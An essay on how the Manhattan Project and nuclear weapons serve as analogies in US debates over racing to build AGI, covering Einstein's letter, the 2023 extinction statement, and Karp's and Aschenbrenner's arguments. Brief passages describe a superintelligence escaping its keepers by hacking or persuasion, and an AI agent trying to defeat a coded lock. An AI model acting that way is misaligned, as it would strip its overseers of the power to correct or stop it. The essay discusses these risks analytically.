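# The Manhattan Project and the nuclear comparison in national-security responses to AI danger

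## The Manhattan Project, AGI and the warnings of 2023

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2023, it has come up repeatedly in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence, both from people who fear the technology and from people who want the United States to have it first.

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of leading laboratories, signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction, a danger it listed alongside nuclear war. Eighteen months later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that advises the US Congress, made its top recommendation a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Some of the physicists who first urged work on an atomic bomb reasoned in much this way and had serious grounds for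 it, although building a technology as fast as possible is not the obvious precaution if it could kill everyone. Whether the same reasoning works for AI depends on what their situation has in common with the present one.

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, defines AGI more strictly, as having powers of reasoning beyond those of humans. Superintelligence is a further step, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The distinction matters because an argument about the dangers of one can easily become a case for building the other.

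Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they built. Bostrom sketched one way this could happen without any enemy being involved. A superintelligence that could only exchange text with its human keepers might hack its way out or talk someone into helping it, and then act through people it had persuaded or machines it had taken over.

### From Einstein's letter to an approved program

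Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would use this discovery to build a weapon, and he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, thought a chain reaction was almost certain to come soon, but bombs were only "conceivable – though much less certain". A bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for an intermediary between the administration and the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and help in speeding up laboratory work, with private money if necessary. His two clues about Germany were that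 it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American experiments.

The economist Alexander Sachs brought Einstein's letter to Roosevelt on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a committee within days, but its first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). The Army did not set up its bomb organization until August 1942, nearly three years after Roosevelt received the letter. The popular story that the letter launched the Manhattan Project leaves out this delay.

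A stronger argument came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated that about a pound of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Their figure was too low by a factor of about 30, according to a 1994 note in a reprint, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. They had assumed that neutrons split uranium-235 roughly three times as readily as they do, and the calculation of critical mass cubes that error. But a bomb with a core 30 times as heavy would still fit in an aircraft, and the strategic half of their paper did not depend on the exact figure.

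The original case for racing to build the atomic bomb is in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. Frisch and Peierls (1940) called the weapon "practically irresistible" and saw no shelter that could protect people on a large scale. They had no information that Germany was working on it. But the relevant physics was in print, so they thought a German project was "quite conceivable", and it would be hard to detect. If Germany did get the bomb, the best reply would be to threaten it with another. Separating the uranium would take months even if everything went well, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They therefore argued that Britain should begin at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. They doubted that Britain should attack with it, given the number of civilians it would kill.

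The argument requires only that a German bomb was possible and that firm evidence of one would come too late. Both can be true even of a rival that has done no work on a bomb.

In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported to the Americans that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Gosling treats that report as the turning point. By early 1942 the United States was at war, and its scientific leaders believed they might be behind Germany. Roosevelt wrote in March that time was "very much of the essence". The Army established the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, General Leslie Groves took charge in September, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December. American aircraft dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, a little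 over two and a half years after that approval.

Germany was hardly nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Bostrom judges the fear of a German bomb reasonable given what people knew when the project started, which seems right. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail.

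### What made it a crash program

A crash program is a state-directed effort that spends whatever is needed to reach one technical goal as early as possible. The Manhattan Project is the standard example. In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four candidate methods for producing bomb material, three that separated uranium-235 and one that made plutonium in a reactor. Nobody could tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they and the Army dropped one, the centrifuge, and took the others to full scale without pilot plants. Groves froze designs before the research behind them was finished.

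This saved time but caused much trouble. When the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started up in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out, and Groves had to shut the first unit down. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets.

Published costs differ a little, mainly because they cover different periods. Stine (2009) gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. The official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson includes monthly accounts, which a reader copied out beneath *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). These add up to $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.19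 billion by the end of 1946. The familiar figure of $2 billion is therefore about right for the war itself.

Stine estimates that the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. Writers on AI now cite the GDP figure, often without saying that it covers only that year. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, write that the project "consumed 0.4% of the U.S. GDP". The Apollo program also reached 0.4% of GDP at its peak.

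Early estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost were far too low. One put it at $148 million through 1944. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for Roosevelt, guessed $400 million, a fifth of the eventual cost, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013).

The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares its workforce and plant to the whole American automobile industry. Turnover was so high that many more people worked on the bomb in total. Wellerstein estimates about half a million up to August 1945. This estimate is rough because he had to assume an average rate of replacement, and some people may have been hired twice.

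Few of the Manhattan Project's workers were scientists. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4% of spending, while the factories at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, accounted for about 80%. Private companies did much of the work at these factories under contract to the Army, so it is fair to call the project government-led but not government-built. The chemical firm DuPont took on plutonium production, although its managers had told Groves that they thought success by 1945 was unlikely. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, Tennessee Eastman ran it, and Westinghouse and General Electric supplied equipment.

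In Wellerstein's view, secrecy shaped everything else about the project. Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous" to defend the budget before a congressional committee, and the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. In February 1944, congressional leaders approved what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about. Many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard the news on the radio after Hiroshima. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies had penetrated the project deeply, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

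The same secrecy made it easy for the project's purpose to change. The bomb began as a deterrent against Germany and became a weapon for use against Japan, and fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy. Wellerstein also points out that nobody publicly called for a Manhattan Project in 1942, and that anyone who had would have drawn the attention of the project's security officers. A public call for an AI Manhattan Project, which rivals can read as easily as Congress can, lacks the secrecy that the original project's organizers cared about most.

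### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The first two signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. Others include the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bill Gates and a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, but leaders of Meta did not.

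The sentence's stated aim was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show people who took them seriously how many others did too. It gives AI, pandemics and nuclear war a similar place among the world's priorities. It doesn't compare AI to a bomb or mention racing, China or who should build advanced AI. Listing AI beside nuclear war doesn't imply that a country should race to build advanced AI, just as listing pandemics doesn't imply that a country should create one.

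The organizers emphasized the nuclear parallel more when they presented the statement to journalists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline and went on to mention J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos. Even so, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, drew a lesson about cooperation from nuclear history, arguing that the world had worked together to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort over AI. He also called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". Those conversations included Szilard's with Einstein and Frisch's with Peierls.

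Much of the first response was about regulation. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Altman suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objected that equating AI with nuclear attack risked reviving the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

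Bostrom had called a closely related worry an "attention hazard", the risk that drawing attention to a danger shows others that it is worth pursuing, even when the underlying ideas are already public. Someone seeking power or a means of harm has countless avenues to try, and experts who announce which one frightens them most narrow the search. In Bostrom's example, if defenders talk mainly about viral attack, an adversary may infer that viruses are the promising weapon. Trying to suppress discussion can make things worse, because others can infer from the secrecy that there is something valuable to find. Frisch and Peierls had recognised the risk of drawing attention in 1940, when they asked for their memorandum to stay secret because a rumour might "set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

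A defence ministry may likewise read a warning that ranks AI with nuclear war as a report of a weapon. That is a reason to take the hazard seriously, but it falls well short of showing that the 2023 statement caused the 2024 recommendation. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users before most officials heard warnings of extinction, and governments had many other reasons to notice AI. Bostrom set out to catalogue such hazards without estimating how common or serious they are.

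### From warning to recommendation

Arguing from the 2023 statement to a crash program requires several claims that the signatories did not make. The statement listed AI risk alongside nuclear war as a priority, but the case for a crash program also requires that AI be to this century what the bomb was to the last. It assumes that a rival may develop AGI first and that this would be intolerable. It also assumes that the United States is safest if it develops AGI before that rival, and that a state-directed program is the way to do so.

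A person could accept any of these claims and reject the next. AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons without giving its first owner lasting power over others, and a rival might exist but not be racing.

Loss of control is the biggest problem for the argument that the United States should build AGI before a rival does. Frisch and Peierls could assume that a British bomb would do nothing until the British decided to use it, so building one made sense as an answer to a German bomb. People who expect AI to escape its makers' control cannot assume this about an American AGI, and they think the program that wins the race may itself cause the disaster.

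## What people mean when they compare AI to nuclear weapons

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons make at least four different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- The danger claim is that AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons. Elon Musk went further in a remark that Klyman and Piliero quote, saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk".
- The weapon claim is that advanced AI could give whoever gets it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Dario Amodei's phrase for the result was an "eternal 1991", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. The United States and its allies would keep forever the supremacy they had after the Soviet Union fell.
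- The building claim is that a government should develop AI as the United States developed the bomb, in a crash program. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes the US–China commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" such AI.
- The governance claim is that states should control AI with the tools they developed for nuclear technology. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, said that with its competitors the United States must find "the permissive action link for AI". Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, and Klyman and Piliero note that the Americans shared the technology with the Soviet Union.

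None of these claims entails another. A catastrophic loss of control over AI would confirm the danger claim but not the weapon claim or the building claim, and nuclear-style inspections might not work on software that anyone could copy. If AI instead let one country disable its rivals' forces with little loss of life, and private companies built it without help from the state, the weapon claim would be true, the danger claim false, and the building claim irrelevant. Inspectors might still have nothing they could usefully inspect.

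The building claim could hold for a technology that neither threatens nor defeats anyone. Apollo was a crash program, and much of what it won was prestige. Similarly, a government might license AI developers as it licenses nuclear power stations, with safety reviews and compulsory insurance, simply because failures are expensive.

Some writers accept some of these claims and reject others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* makes a strong form of the danger claim, rating powerful AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons unless people can be sure of controlling it. But the project it proposes would bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. It would copy the wartime project's speed but not its race for a weapon. An article in AI Frontiers grants that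 superintelligence could upend the military balance, but argues that a race to build it would undermine American security, a danger it calls the "Manhattan Trap". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and reject the kind of treaty that the governance claim would suggest.

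### Which relations carry over

An analogy applies the relations in a familiar case to a new one. Computer chips are physically unlike enriched uranium, but they may play the same role in building advanced AI that it plays in building a bomb, as the scarce ingredient every builder needs. If they do, a government that controls the ingredient can control the product in both cases. Makrehchi (2025) draws this kind of analogy in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, comparing the two technologies by their consequences rather than their physics.

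Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, but the counts don't show whether the comparison holds. A difference matters only if one of the four claims requires AI and nuclear weapons to be alike in that respect. Both technologies have peaceful and violent uses, both could kill on a vast scale, and great powers compete over both. These similarities are enough to make the danger claim worth taking seriously, but they are little help in estimating how likely the harm is.

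The comparison of chips with uranium is more disputed. Klyman and Piliero think it broadly holds, since few actors have the computing power to build leading models and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds that AI's supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

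Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, disagree. They argue that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can reliably keep from others. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The disagreement is partly about how long controls can work. The small number of suppliers gives governments a good place to apply pressure now, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls buy time. But they deny that the pressure can last as it does with fissile material, for which a bomb-maker has no substitute.

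Nuclear technology is also far narrower than AI. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and Horowitz and Kahn regard weapons as by far the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or to be military uses other than weapons, such as helping officers make decisions. This difference matters most for the governance claim. Nuclear agreements work partly because a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and the United States has agreements roughly like this with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero overstate the distinction between civilian and military production, since France separates plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations. But the distinction is even less clear for AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist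 make a nerve agent, and there is no separate stage of production for inspectors to forbid.

Private companies own most of the technology. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. According to AI Frontiers, investors have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion to Stargate, a private American data-center venture, while the whole Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) concludes that governments will therefore get access to new capabilities without controlling the timeline or the priorities.

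The main change since the Manhattan Project is who decides what to build. The project's contractors worked for the Army, which set the goal and took all the output. AI firms today already have their own plans and customers, so a state that wanted to run an AI program the same way would have to take them over, hire them, or compete with them for engineers.

Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, the ease of copying a model most weakens the idea of a lasting lead. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Makrehchi points out that models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, whereas a bomb requires rare materials and complex industrial facilities. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards with a little more training, and that models one generation behind the best are often free to download. Spies saved the Soviet Union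 time by stealing bomb designs, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only the computers to run it.

Companies also deliberately release AI to the public. Gibbons quotes a recent *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear–AI analogy, which finds "no comparable analog" to this with nuclear weapons. Gibbons still sees one useful similarity in who makes the decision. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies make release decisions that might eventually harm millions. Unlike a launch, a released model does its damage later, when other people misuse it, but in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgment. Members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require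 more than one person to agree to a launch.

Requiring a second signature before a nuclear launch or an AI release is among the better uses of the comparison, because the requirement makes sense regardless of how the technologies' physics or markets differ. It should be easier to arrange for AI, because a company can delay a release for weeks while others examine the model, whereas a president facing an attack may have only minutes to decide.

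No event has shown the danger of AI the way the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world, within days, what an atomic bomb could do. Horowitz and Kahn think that later nuclear controls rested on a consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that no similar consensus exists for AI. Even with that consensus, countries took 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Horowitz and Kahn also say that nuclear weapons have "binary" value, since a country either has one or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how others must treat its owner. They compare AI instead to engines and electricity, which are worth more as they work better.

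If they are right, present AI offers no single threshold that a country could win by crossing first, and this weakens the weapon claim. They call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, but they allow that a breakthrough in it might create such a threshold and give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. This is a large concession, because people who make the weapon claim usually have superintelligence in mind.

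The CISAC essay suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The harm would spread through one system after another in ways that are hard to predict, and the essay describes a similar process in which disinformation, polarization and faked media weaken people's shared sense of reality. This comparison is a helpful correction to the picture of AI as a bomb that either goes off or doesn't. It also gives governments less reason to race, since no country would gain from a nuclear winter. But the essay's examples are far less severe than extinction, and slow damage now does not rule out a sudden catastrophe later.

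The last difference is that AI systems may act on their own. Makrehchi counts autonomous agents that pursue the wrong goals among AI's irreversible dangers. This difference affects even Matheny's modest proposal. A coded lock works on a warhead partly because the warhead cannot try to open it, but a capable AI agent might try to open one.

### Uses that do not need a close fit

Sophia Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that critics who list such differences overlook much of what scholars do with the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work on AI risk or governance that explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory,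 works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing law to cover AI weapons. Her final list has 43 works.

Hatz sorts studies that compare AI to nuclear technology by the problem they address. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts to control it. Others deal with security and strategy among rival powers, or with international institutions and agreements. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation and draws on the rules for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance.

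Hatz's four problem areas do not include a crash program. Her introduction mentions a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project as one policy idea in circulation, but the scholars she cites on the wartime years mostly draw warnings from them. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the project. He concluded that AI developers cannot put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because even with security like that at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. The scholars who take the nuclear comparison most seriously therefore offer little support for the building claim, the one that has gone furthest in Washington.

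Her central finding is that several uses of the comparison do not depend on close similarity. Concepts from nuclear strategy help people describe an AI rivalry precisely, including what is new about it. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another feel less safe, with the economics of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Nuclear history also provides warnings, and here differences can be as useful as similarities, because working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for software teaches people something about software. And because statesmen of the 1940s seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, scholars can raise equally bold ideas for AI without sounding absurd.

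Hatz's selection rules favor this conclusion. A scholar who examined the nuclear case and found nothing worth borrowing would be less likely to write a paper that met her criteria. The review shows convincingly that people use the comparison in these ways, but it doesn't test whether the comparison led them to better policies. Hatz also notes that Zaidi and Dafoe, two scholars of early nuclear control, warn that there is only one historical case to learn from.

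Hatz and the critics disagree less than they seem to about copying nuclear governance directly. Horowitz and Kahn, like Klyman and Piliero, mainly attack the governance claim, and Hatz reports that most studies of an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency stress the idea's limits. Their main disagreement is over how the comparison affects people's thinking. Horowitz and Kahn say that it raises false hopes of stopping the spread of models, overemphasizes weapons, and takes time away from more practical work, such as setting standards like those in civil aviation. Klyman and Piliero would look to agreements that restrain behavior, such as the one under which American and Soviet ships gave warning of dangerous maneuvers. Hatz answers that policymakers already use the nuclear analogy, so somebody should examine it carefully.

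Her answer works for scholars, who can borrow the security dilemma without the rest of the nuclear comparison. It is less reassuring about officials and voters, who may hear "nuclear" and think of a weapon that their side must have first. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion from October 2026, the nuclear specialists Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda draw a lesson from nuclear history that gives little support to that reaction. They argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before aiming for international frameworks.

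Gibbons is more worried about policy than about scholarship. Besides the launch decision, she names nuclear safety and the Manhattan Project framing as parts of the analogy that analysts have neglected. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of a crash program's purpose.

### "Manhattan Project 2"

In February 2025, around the time he visited Oak Ridge, US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department later wrote on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, which describes how the administration borrows the language of the nuclear arms race.

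It is hard to tell which of the four claims this is. Neither remark mentions danger or proposes any form of control. The building claim seems the natural reading because Wright named the program itself, but the two remarks differ. The commission was asking for something that did not yet exist, while Wright was describing a race already under way, in which private companies were doing most of the building with their own money. If those companies were still in charge in ten years, the commission would not have got what it asked for, but Wright would have no reason to retract his remark.

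The department's promise to win is closer to the weapon claim, because if one country wins the race, others lose. But countries also compete for markets and prestige, and the post doesn't say what the winner would get. Amodei's "eternal 1991" is much more specific about that.

When Energy Secretary Wright compares AI to the Manhattan Project, he most likely means that AI matters enormously and that the country should commit fully to developing it. His department also grew out of the wartime project and still owns the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Federal programs have since also adopted the Manhattan label. Someone could use the phrase in this sense while thinking AI no more dangerous than electricity. But a cautious official in Beijing who had only the phrase to go on would still have to allow for the possibility that Wright meant a weapon.

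## Commentators who called for a state-led race to AGI

In the year and a half before Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2", several writers and policy groups used the nuclear comparison to call for the American state to mobilize. They all wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but for different reasons. Some started from the danger of AI and argued that the country could manage it only by leading, so they had to show that racing makes people safer. Others argued from rivalry alone, treating catastrophe as a side issue or leaving it out, and had to show only that racing makes the United States stronger.

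### Karp and Einstein's letter

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to American and allied armed forces and intelligence agencies. His New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), appeared on 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement and four days after the film *Oppenheimer* opened. It described a choice between halting the most advanced AI and experimenting more freely with a technology that might shape this century's politics as nuclear arms shaped the last century's. This is a mild form of the weapon claim, since Karp never says that the first country to build the technology would permanently dominate the rest.

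Karp thought fears about AI were "not unjustified", and he wanted technical barriers and rules to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defense networks and air traffic control. But he rejected the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which had more than 33,000 signatures, because he thought America's adversaries would not stop to hold the same debate. His case for building AI would be just as strong without the paragraphs on its dangers, because it does not depend on the risk of catastrophe.

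Karp's recommendation was also more modest than later ones. He asked for closer collaboration between the state and the technology industry, and he criticized engineers at Google and Microsoft who had protested against military contracts. He proposed no agency, budget or deadline, so he did not make the building claim.

The essay ends with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Karp quotes its request for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action", but drops the "if necessary" when he concludes that AI's capabilities should prompt "swift action now". He says that the bomb's raw power prompted the letter and leaves out Germany, although Einstein's only evidence of a rival concerned Germany. Mentioning Germany might have led readers to ask what evidence Karp had. He writes that "our adversaries" will proceed, but never names China or describes any foreign program.

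Karp told his readers that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and that its interests and the country's were aligned. Meyer (2023) was less comfortable with that alignment in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*. Palantir's stake is a good reason to want evidence about what adversaries are doing, but it doesn't show that Karp is wrong about them.

Karp has since expanded his argument without changing it much. The biographer Walter Isaacson endorsed Karp's 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, as a rallying cry for a return to the cooperation between industry and government of the Second World War. The Nation (2025) interpreted Karp as supporting a new global arms race in technology. The Nation (2026) reported that Palantir had accepted a $1 billion contract with the Department of Homeland Security, and quoted Karp as saying that he wants less war and that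 the best technology is what stops it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner was an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that is still the fullest argument that the danger of AI calls for a government-led race. Fortune (2025) compares its purpose to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which aimed to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner (2024) makes all four of the nuclear claims, and his argument depends on combining them.

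He begins with a forecast. In the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, AI went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. BMann Consulting's *Article* calls the essay "a form of American propaganda" but reproduces its summary, according to which the computing power behind leading models was growing roughly threefold a year. He thought better algorithms added about as much again. Together these make a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain over four years, before counting the benefit of turning chatbots into agents that can work alone. A second jump as large would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A hundred million copies of the AGI could then automate AI research, making a decade's progress in a year, and superintelligence would follow by 2030.

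People can measure the trends in computing and algorithms, at least roughly, but how much those trends improve AI's abilities is a matter of judgment. The comparison with schoolchildren makes that judgment look more like a measurement than it is.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner says that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate those without it. His main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would give a country the kind of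 advantage the coalition had in 1991, and he thinks a few months might be enough.

Unlike Iraq in the Gulf War, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. The Gulf War is not evidence for any of these claims. An army can win a tank battle without destroying every enemy tank, but an attack on a nuclear arsenal can fail disastrously if even a few warheads survive.

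In June 2024 he thought China's best models were comparable to those of America's second-tier labs, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. In his view, China could then catch up by stealing American methods and by outbuilding the United States, since in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole American system has. He says he doesn't know the Party's intentions, but that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort anyway. Frisch and Peierls had argued the same way about Germany.

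In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He finds it absurd that the US government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects officials to act late but then quickly, and cites two precedents. The atomic bomb project started slowly, and during the Covid pandemic Congress went within weeks from complacency to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP.

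He envisions a looser project than the wartime program, which the Army controlled. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government might form a joint venture. The labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, to avoid repeating the wartime secrecy toward Congress. Once the danger had passed, companies could pursue civilian uses, as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

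His case for putting the government in charge rests only partly on China. He argues that a chief executive with private control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusts constitutional checks on an army more than he trusts the boards of AI companies. He adds that start-ups cannot keep out foreign spies and that commercial competition would push them to neglect safety.

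Aschenbrenner says twice that he is mainly predicting that the project will come, whether people like it or not. But he also recommends it, calling it the only sane option and urging that it begin early. The prediction doesn't support the recommendation, since governments often do things that are both foreseeable and unwise. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts his premises about the technology as plausible but argues that a government takeover need not follow. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that the recommendation is strange coming from a self-described believer in the private sector, and calls it the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. That overstates it, since Aschenbrenner says the project need not involve literal nationalization.

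### Szilard, secrecy and the lead that buys time

Aschenbrenner's essay presents Szilard partly as a man who saw the bomb coming while his colleagues laughed at him. Aschenbrenner believes that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, are now in that position with AI. Szilard's example is weak evidence that they are right, because historians seldom write about people who warned of things that never happened.

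The essay gives more weight to Szilard's advocacy of secrecy. *Lock Down the Labs* retells a story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually kept the result to himself. Early in 1941, Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got it wrong. There was no published figure to correct his error, so the Germans settled on heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed their project.

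Aschenbrenner thinks that today's AI labs are giving away their equivalent of the graphite results. Thousands of employees have access to important secrets, some of which a person could explain in an hour. According to his indictment, a Google engineer copied company code into Apple Notes, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them without anyone noticing. Aschenbrenner estimates that the methods American labs were developing could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power. In June 2024 he predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

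His remedy includes data centers cut off from outside networks, research in rooms built for classified work, constant monitoring of staff, and a rule that no one can run code without a second person's approval. He argues that even if these measures slowed American research by 10%, the country would be better off than with a faster program that China could copy.

The graphite story shows that withholding one result can help, but it is weak evidence for a government project. Fermi kept the result quiet voluntarily, before the Army was involved with the bomb, and the Army's project leaked badly despite its secrecy. A correct measurement would have given Germany a better moderator, but Germany would still have lacked the vast factories that the Americans also needed.

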